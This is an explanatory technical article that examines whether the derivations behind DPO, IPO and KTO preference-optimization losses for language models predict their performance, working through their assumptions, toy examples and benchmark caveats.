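# Did the derivations of IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO predict how well they performed?

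## What does DPO's derivation prove, and what would it mean for a derivation to predict a ranking?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented it as a simpler way than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer a fluent model towards the text people want. Four related methods followed within about a year: Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). Each came with its own argument for the form of its training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

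To test whether the method with the best argument is also the best method, we first need to know what such an argument establishes. We start with DPO's derivation because the later methods either extend it or remove parts of it.

### From preference pairs to an objective

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The product of these probabilities along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of the whole answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution over answers. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. Preference training comes next and uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

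The preferences in the pairs can come from another network instead of from people. For some of its training data, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, scored them with an automatic ranker, and kept the top answer as chosen and the bottom one as rejected.

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. The first fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$. To connect numbers with choices it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

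$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88%. DPO's derivation depends on the fact that only the difference affects these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves them unchanged.

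The second stage adjusts the policy so that its answers earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers the policy produces, and beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. Without the penalty, a policy can drift into odd answers that happen to score highly under the reward model. This stage takes a lot of compute and effort, because the model has to generate fresh answers throughout training and engineers have to tune several sensitive settings at once.

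### The derivation in four steps

DPO starts from exactly this objective and treats the reward as some fixed function. Nothing is new yet.

The second step solves the objective on paper. Dividing by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(x,y)}\right], \quad\text{where}\quad u(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

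This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind only a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

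$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a prompt's three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With beta at 0.5, it gives them 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A smaller beta gives the reward more influence, and a large one keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

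In this toy case $Z(x)$ is a sum of three terms, but for a real model it sums over every string the model could produce, and nobody can compute it. That is why the closed form, which researchers knew before DPO, had not replaced reinforcement learning.

The third step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

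So the reward equals a scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the toy case with beta at 1, the second and third answers have log-ratios of 0.23 and 1.23. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.77, gives their rewards of 1 and 2.

The fourth step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. (In the toy case, 1.23 minus 0.23 is 1, the true gap in reward.) Preference probabilities now depend only on things that a computer can evaluate. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

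$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \quad\text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The scaled log-ratio $s_\theta$ is an implicit reward, a score computed from model probabilities without a separate reward model. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that the loss takes four lines of code.

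*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that writing the reward in terms of the policy loses no generality. Reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy. If beta is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each family of such functions has exactly one member of the form $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Searching over policies therefore covers every reward function, up to differences that can't be detected from preference data.

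If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the policy can represent any distribution over answers, and unlimited preference pairs cover every answer, then the policy that minimizes DPO's loss is the one RLHF would reach with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer. This is a strong result, but it only establishes where the minimum is. It implies nothing about how training moves towards that minimum, or about any rival loss. Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalizes outside its training distribution and how over-optimization would show up in it.

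### Where the assumptions enter

The fourth step assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which restricts preferences more than it appears to. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The model then implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time, because the reward gaps add up. It also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes this limitation but still adopts the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, adds that disagreement among annotators is another violation, and that pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover the separate tastes of a mixed group.

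The second step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent all of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward lies outside the set of implicit rewards the network can express, DPO finds the nearest expressible one, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

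Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy that starts out uniform and has one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, with the third in between. Suppose the data are clean, unlimited and generated by the Bradley–Terry model, but consist mostly of comparisons between the first and third answers. Those comparisons correctly show the first beating the third, and the policy can fit them only by raising the parameter. This also lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best one, and expected reward falls below its starting value.

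With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the parameter in the same example moves down, towards the best answer. A short calculation from the example's numbers shows that it moves the wrong way once the misleading pair is more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two. The policy in the example has only one parameter, and the analysis holds for large beta, where the policy stays near its starting point. The example therefore shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how badly it fails in a language model with billions of parameters.

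A limited network does not always count against DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF under unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the reward model is weak and the policy is capable, DPO does better, because RLHF loses information when it fits the reward model. This second case occurs in practice, as OpenAI's early RLHF work paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. If both the reward model and the policy fall short, which method does better depends on the details.

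Coverage is a further condition. The loss depends only on answers that appear in the data, while the KL penalty in the original objective averages over whatever the policy generates. An answer that appears in no pair can therefore gain probability without changing the loss. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, which means that the reference policy, from which the pairs come, must give reasonable probability to any answer that any policy might generate. Without it, a policy trained by DPO can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though the derivation began with a penalty on that divergence. RLHF needs only a weaker condition, since it samples from the policy and measures the divergence directly. When Song and colleagues added such sampling to DPO, in a hybrid called HyPO, the model stayed closer to the reference on a summarization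 task and also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. This is decent evidence that the gap in the theory has practical effects.

The coverage and expressiveness assumptions interact. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss falls because the pair is better separated, but the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable when both answers in the data are mediocre and the network generalizes from them to something better. They also show that without such generalization, the probability can go to bad answers instead. So the limited, structured network that breaks the assumption in the second step also lets DPO cope with data that break the coverage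 assumption. It would be hard to guess from the derivation alone which effect is larger.

Finally, real datasets are finite. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly $k \log d / n$. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. They designed the task to separate the two methods, but it satisfies every other assumption of the derivation.

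### Four checks on a derivation

A later loss can depart from DPO's template at several points. Four questions locate the departure:

1. Is there a stated objective or preference model from which the loss is supposed to follow? A loss can also come from a plausible intuition about gradients, which may work well but leaves nothing to be faithful to.
2. With unlimited data, does the policy that minimizes the loss solve that objective? This is a question of mathematics, and it has an answer before anyone trains a model.
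3. Does the loss keep the reference policy where the objective needs it? In DPO the reference comes from the KL penalty, and removing it changes the optimum found in the second step.
4. Does the loss use the true probability of the whole answer? Some losses use an average per token instead. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability one half, has a true probability of about one in a thousand and a per-token average of one half. Such averages do not sum to one over all answers, so the step that identifies the optimal policy no longer goes through.

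DPO passes all four, given its assumptions. Of the later losses, IPO and KTO keep the reference policy, while ORPO and SimPO drop it and average over tokens, according to the formulas Meng and colleagues list.

The checks measure how completely a loss follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. A loss can pass every check and still rest on a poor model of human choice. A loss that fails a check may still work well for reasons outside its derivation, but its good results are then not evidence for the theory behind it.

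### What a derivation might predict

"Prediction" can mean three things here, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for the others.

In the narrowest sense, a theory predicts behaviour: it implies that some quantity will move in a certain way during training, and someone measures it. For DPO, the difference in implicit reward between two answers should approach the log-odds with which annotators prefer one to the other. Raheja and Pochhi have behaviour in mind when they call their taxonomy of methods "predictive". They hold that failures such as overlong answers, or a falling probability for chosen answers, arise from particular combinations of design choices. But a prediction has to name a failure in advance, and researchers had already reported these when the survey appeared, so the taxonomy only explains them.

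Proving that a loss solves its objective is usually not enough to predict that it will score higher than another loss. Theory alone can rank two methods if they share an objective and one solves it less well. DPO and RLHF share an objective, but Shi and colleagues find that which one does better depends on the relative capacity of the two networks. Methods that maximize different things have to be compared on some common scale, and in this literature the scale is usually a benchmark that appears in none of the derivations. Predicting which method wins then requires two further assumptions, that the benchmark rewards what the objective rewards and that training gets close to the minimum.

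Four benchmarks recur in the comparisons. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 questions drawn from five datasets, and GPT-4 Turbo chooses between those answers and its own. Papers usually report the length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for the length of the answers. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, but uses 500 technical problem-solving queries and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a GPT-4 judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with a single numerical answer, so scoring requires no judge.

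The first three therefore measure how highly one family of judge models rates a model's answers on a modest number of questions. At a raw win rate of about 20% on 805 questions, simple sampling error is around 1.4 points, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference. GSM8K measures whether preference training has helped or damaged the model's arithmetic, which is not part of any derivation in this family.

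The last sense is continued use, meaning that practitioners adopt the method and still use it years later. This is influenced by scores, memory, compute, software support and how well the method works with careless settings. Some of these factors follow from the algebra. Because $Z(x)$ cancels, DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training, so a reader of the paper in May 2023 could have predicted that it would take little compute to run. The other factors took longer to learn. By Lambert's account, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and it took until about the autumn of that year for people to find the data and settings that made DPO work, with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

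## What do IPO and KTO derive, and from what premises?

DPO's derivation treats every preference pair as evidence about a difference in reward. IPO and KTO keep DPO's reference policy but replace this premise. IPO works directly with the probability that one answer beats another, without assuming that rewards underlie the comparisons. KTO uses answers individually labeled as good or bad instead of comparisons. Its model of what people value comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between monetary gambles.

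### One objective with an adjustable function

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point to two approximations in RLHF. The first is replacing comparisons between answers with a reward for each answer. The second is relying on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first by using the Bradley–Terry model to relate comparisons to rewards.

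Their alternative is an objective that contains only preference probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. $\tau$ plays the same role as beta in DPO's objective. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much credit the policy gets for a given probability of winning.

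Setting $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds, gives DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective becomes the RLHF objective that DPO solves.

The problem that Azar and colleagues find in DPO arises because log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. IPO uses the identity instead, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the first improvement counts for 0.23 and the second for less than 0.01. The quantity that IPO weighs against the KL penalty is then the probability that one of the policy's answers beats an answer from $\mu$. That can't exceed 1, so a strong enough penalty can always outweigh it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses the same contrast between log-odds and the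 identity to explain why IPO should resist over-optimization.

### From the objective to a squared loss

The derivation begins as DPO's does. Leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(p^*(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big)$$

where $p^*(y \succ \mu)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\mu$. Comparing two answers removes the normalizing constant. Write $h_\pi(y,y')$ for the log-ratio of $y$ minus the log-ratio of $y'$. At the optimum,

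$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

One could train a policy by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. But the dataset doesn't contain the average win rates on the right side, only the winner of each comparison.

Azar and colleagues therefore substitute the label, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. The label is the wrong target for any single pair, but on average it gives the same loss up to a constant that the policy can't affect. The errors cancel because $h$ is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$, both answers are drawn independently from $\mu$, and each answer's labels average to its win rate over the many answers it is compared with.

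Each preference pair now counts twice. With the chosen answer first, the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$. With the rejected answer first, the target is 0, and $h$ only changes sign. The average of $(h - 1/\tau)^2$ and $h^2$ is smallest halfway between the targets, which gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5. This means the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's should be $e^5$, or about 148, times the ratio under the reference policy.

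With unlimited data, the policy that minimizes this loss solves the stated objective. Azar and colleagues also prove that this policy is the only minimizer, provided $\mu$ and the reference policy give probability to the same answers. They show why the condition matters using an example with three answers, only two of which $\mu$ produces. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two answers' probabilities but allows the third any share. DPO has the same coverage problem. Even with full coverage, a single pair constrains only the ratio between its two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, therefore doesn't stop either probability from moving far from the reference.

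IPO passes all four checks on a derivation, but one of its premises is that the two answers in a pair are independent draws, which it needs in order to replace win rates with labels. Meng and colleagues built their pairs by keeping the best and worst of five answers, so their data don't meet this condition.

The optimum also depends on $\mu$. An answer that beats weak opponents and loses to strong ones will have a high win rate if $\mu$ produces mostly weak ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO's optimum as a function of the sampling distribution, the preferences and the reference policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes IPO as "preference model free", and IPO does assume no formula that links preferences to rewards. When the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data cover every answer, DPO's optimum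 does not depend on $\mu$, because the opponents' average reward is only a constant.

### A preference that always goes one way

Suppose there are two answers, everyone prefers the first, and both $\mu$ and the reference policy give each a probability of one half. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a preference probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy gives the second answer zero probability whatever the value of beta. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty for dropping the second answer is finite.

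DPO's loss on this pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. With beta at 0.1, the loss is 0.31 at a gap of 10, 0.007 at 50, and 0.00005 at 100.

Under IPO, the first answer has a win rate of 3/4 against $\mu$, because half the time it is compared with the second answer and wins, and half the time it is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. The second answer's win rate is 1/4. The optimal probability of the first answer is therefore $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.993 when $\tau$ is 0.1, 0.62 when $\tau$ is 1, and close to one half when $\tau$ is very large. So $\tau$ still controls how far the policy moves.

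More generally, if people prefer the first answer with probability $p$, DPO's optimal gap is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and IPO's is $\frac{1}{\tau}(p - \frac12)$.

| Share preferring the first answer | DPO's optimal gap, times beta | IPO's optimal gap, times $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

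For preferences near 50%, the values in DPO's column are about four times those in IPO's, so IPO with a given $\tau$ behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ four times as large. This difference in scale explains much of the apparent difference between the methods at equal settings, but rescaling cannot remove the difference near 100%.

Datasets often show unanimous preferences even though people are seldom unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and if each pair has only one label, every preference looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues therefore expect overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, which can give a vast number of possible answers.

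Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF might suffer less, though they don't test the explanation. In practice, a reward model underfits such data and gives finite rewards, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO doesn't train a reward model, so it lacks this protection. Shi and colleagues found that RLHF can lose information when it fits a reward model, so an imperfect fit may both hurt and help.

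The example correctly shows where the loss has its minimum, but training may stop long before the gap becomes extreme, because a language model shares its parameters across all prompts and is usually trained on each pair only a few times. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can also limit overfitting.

### Experiments with lists of answers

All the experiments in the paper are small bandit problems with no prompt or text. The policy chooses from a fixed list of options and has one adjustable number per option.

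Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three options with one comparison of each pair, which ranked A above B and B above C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on A for every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. When $\tau$ is 1, IPO's formula gives probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.23 for C.

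In the IPO paper's second test with three options, one option never wins. DPO reportedly drives that option's probability to zero whatever the value of $\tau$, while IPO doesn't. But the dataset printed for this test contains only two comparisons, both between the other two options and with opposite results. Neither loss would then depend on the third option, so the printed dataset is probably missing a comparison.

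In a problem with four options and some cyclic preferences, they report that IPO and DPO choose different winners when $\tau$ is 0.1. IPO favours the fourth option, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favours the first, and they attribute this to its 99% win rate against the second. But DPO's exact minimum also puts the fourth option first. At that minimum, the fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each option's average win rate, so an option with a higher average gets a higher reward. The fourth option averages 69% and the first 50%, counting each option's win rate against itself as 50%. Since the reference policy is uniform, DPO ranks the options in the same order as their rewards. The reported difference must therefore have another cause, such as the particular comparisons in the sample.

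This calculation holds for any set of preferences with a finite optimum, as long as the reference policy is uniform and the pairs are drawn independently. DPO and IPO then rank the options in the same order but differ in how strongly they favour the better ones.

The largest experiment had 1,000 equally good options and 1,000 random comparisons, so by chance some options only won and others only lost. DPO pushed the probability of some options that only lost down to about $e^{-57}$, while IPO stayed near the uniform policy when $\tau$ was large. At small $\tau$ both did badly. With 100 options, both approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed far fewer of them. In both experiments the correct policy is the reference policy, so a method that stays closer to the reference has a built-in advantage.

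These experiments show that IPO stays closer to the reference policy than DPO does in problems simple enough for training to approach the optimum. Azar and colleagues leave language models to future work, so their conclusion that the experiments "are sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences is too strong.

### What IPO's derivation predicts

For a language model, the derivation has several consequences that an experiment could check:

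- On the training pairs, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios should settle near $1/(2\tau)$. DPO's gap should keep growing with further training.
- Changing $\tau$ should change the distance from the reference policy even when every label is unanimous. In DPO, beta should have less and less influence on that distance as training continues.
- IPO should have the clearest advantage in resisting overfitting when there is one label per pair and training is long. The advantage should shrink with several labels per pair or with early stopping.
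- Some badly ranked pairs should stay badly ranked. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. With $\tau$ at 0.1 this means a factor of 148. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a difference in length can be enough.

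None of this implies that IPO will score higher than DPO on a benchmark. For that to happen, DPO would have to drift far enough from the reference to damage the answers that the benchmark tests. Azar and colleagues claim to have shown IPO's superiority only on their illustrative examples.

### From gambles to answers

Preference pairs are scarce and expensive, while approval or disapproval of a single answer is easier to collect. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a loss that can use these single-answer labels, and bases its form on prospect theory.

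Prospect theory describes how people depart from maximizing expected value. Offered an 80% chance of \$100, a person may accept a certain \$60 instead, although the gamble is worth \$80 on average. Part of the theory is a value function, which depends on how far an outcome $z$ lies from a reference point $z_0$. With $g = z - z_0$, a positive $g$ is a gain and a negative one is a loss:

$$v = g^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad v = -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}$$

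In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median values were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. With these medians, a gain of \$100 has a value of about 58 and a gain of \$200 about 106, so the second hundred adds less than the first. A loss of \$100 has a value of about −129. This greater sensitivity to losses is called loss aversion.

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the same form to text. The outcome is an answer's log-ratio, possibly rescaled, and the reference point is the average of that quantity over some distribution of other answers. They call a loss "human-aware" if, apart from signs and a constant, it is the average of a value function of the outcome minus the reference point. The value function must never decrease, and it must be concave for gains, so each further gain adds no more value than an equal gain before it.

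DPO belongs to this class, with the rejected answer as the reference point and $\log\sigma$ as the value function. IPO's squared loss doesn't fit the same construction, because it rises again once the gap passes the target.

They also claim that PPO-Clip belongs to this class. PPO-Clip is the loss of Proximal Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF typically uses. Their proof is incomplete because it shows only that the value function never decreases, and the definition also requires concavity. The function they construct is exponential up to a cap, so below the cap each further gain adds more value than the last, which violates that requirement.

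The class of human-aware losses is broad, and membership doesn't determine which of two losses is better. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that none is best in every setting.

### KTO's loss and its departures from prospect theory

Write $r$ for an answer's log-ratio. The paper's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

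where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. Training lowers the loss by raising the log-ratio of desirable answers and lowering that of undesirable ones.

In Meng and colleagues' table of losses, the KTO term for the rejected answer has a plus sign where the KTO paper implies a minus. Minimizing the printed loss would make rejected answers more likely. The formula in *SLIME* (2026) agrees with the KTO paper. Meng and colleagues' KTO models improved on their starting points, so the error is probably confined to the table.

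Among other changes to Tversky and Kahneman's function, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function with the logistic function in the loss, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. Both functions are concave for gains and convex for losses, but the logistic function flattens much more, and beta controls how quickly. Between a gain of 1 and a gain of 100, the slope of the power function falls from 0.88 to 0.51, while that of the logistic function, with beta at 0.1, falls by a factor of about 5,500.

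KTO also treats loss aversion differently. The original coefficient $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ depend on the answer's label, so a desirable answer keeps the same weight whether its log-ratio is above or below $z_0$. The two schemes match only if training ends with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

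Both weights default to 1, which means no loss aversion. For unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, and $\lambda_U$ at 1, this puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The recommended range came from tuning. It gives gains at least as much total weight as losses, whereas the median person in the gambling experiments gave losses more than twice as much weight as gains. They suggest that most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

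The KTO paper drops another part of prospect theory, the tendency to misjudge probabilities, on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution over answers. It also concedes that people's value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how they judge text. So prospect theory supplies the general shape of the loss, but the details were chosen for numerical convenience and by tuning.

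### Estimating the reference point

In DPO the rejected answer serves as the reference point. KTO assumes instead that people judge an answer against everything the model might have produced, so its reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. If training makes desirable answers more likely in a crude way that also raises the KL divergence, the reward $r$ and $z_0$ rise together and the loss hardly improves. To make progress, the model has to learn what specifically makes those answers good.

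Measuring $z_0$ properly would mean generating answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO takes a small batch of examples and pairs each prompt with the answer to the next one, so a question about cooking might get an answer about tax. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

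The KTO paper uses mismatched answers to estimate the reference point because annotators or dataset builders often selected the matching ones for being unusually good or bad. It acknowledges that the estimate is biased, but argues that human reference points are biased too, because people give too much weight to whatever they have judged recently. This analogy doesn't show that the two biases are alike.

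The estimate is also not a KL penalty. Training treats $\hat{z}_0$ as a fixed number at each step and doesn't try to reduce it.

### What KTO's theorems establish

KTO's stated aim is to maximize human utility, but the paper has no counterpart to the second step of DPO's derivation. The loss averages utility over answers in the dataset, not over answers the policy would generate. The paper proves particular properties of this loss but doesn't derive the policy that minimizes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues revised their proofs and wording after publication.

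KTO gives extreme examples little weight. An example's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, evaluated at $\beta(r - z_0)$, which is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the score moves away from the reference point in either direction. An answer with $\beta(r - z_0) = -5$ has a weight of 0.007. In DPO, a pair that is wrong by the same amount has a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. An answer labelled desirable that scores very badly therefore has little effect on KTO training. This limits the harm if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the answer is merely hard to learn, the model may underfit.

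KTO's resistance to noise comes more from the logistic function than from Tversky and Kahneman's psychology. KTO uses the logistic function in place of their value function for numerical reasons. The logistic function's slope falls almost to zero far from the reference point, while their function keeps more than half its slope at a distance of 100.

Another theorem shows that two reward functions can imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy but assign different human values to the same answers. Maximizing the likelihood of preferences therefore doesn't determine utility. The proof adds a constant to every reward and keeps the reference point fixed. But the definition of a human-aware loss makes the reference point an average reward, so adding the constant would shift it by the same amount and the difference in human values would vanish. The theorem is correct under its stated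 assumption of a fixed reference point, but the result depends heavily on that assumption.

The last theorem deals with contradictory labels. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 60% of annotators prefer A while 40% prefer B. With beta at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If B was 100 times as likely as A under the reference policy, it is still 1.7 times as likely after DPO, although most annotators prefer A. Under the theorem, each KTO update raises the odds of A when $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer that KTO has better worst-case outcomes.

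But the theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. DPO also moves towards A, and stops where the KL penalty balances the preference. The proof implies that KTO has no such stopping point in this example. Each update makes A more likely, however likely it already is, though the steps become tiny. This holds for every value of beta, even if only 51% of annotators prefer A.

By Azar and colleagues' standard, this is a more serious failure than the one they found in DPO, which goes to the extreme only when preferences are unanimous. They want the policy to stay near the reference when the evidence is weak, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it an advantage of KTO that the majority can override the reference. The two papers disagree about what a good policy is, and neither derivation can settle that.

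### What KTO's derivation predicts

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matches or exceeds DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, but they did not derive this result. They expected single labels to be a weaker signal and hoped that having more of them would compensate. They call it surprising that KTO did as well as DPO on the same data, and offer the results on noise and contradictory labels as possible explanations.

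KTO's derivation implies that it should be able to learn from unpaired answers, and from very unequal numbers of good and bad examples if the weights compensate. During training, examples far from the reference point should contribute almost nothing to the updates. If this causes underfitting, a lower beta and more passes through the data should help. If the theory is right about the reference point, fixing it at zero should make results worse, unless the model has already had SFT on the same desirable answers, because the estimate then falls to nearly zero anyway.

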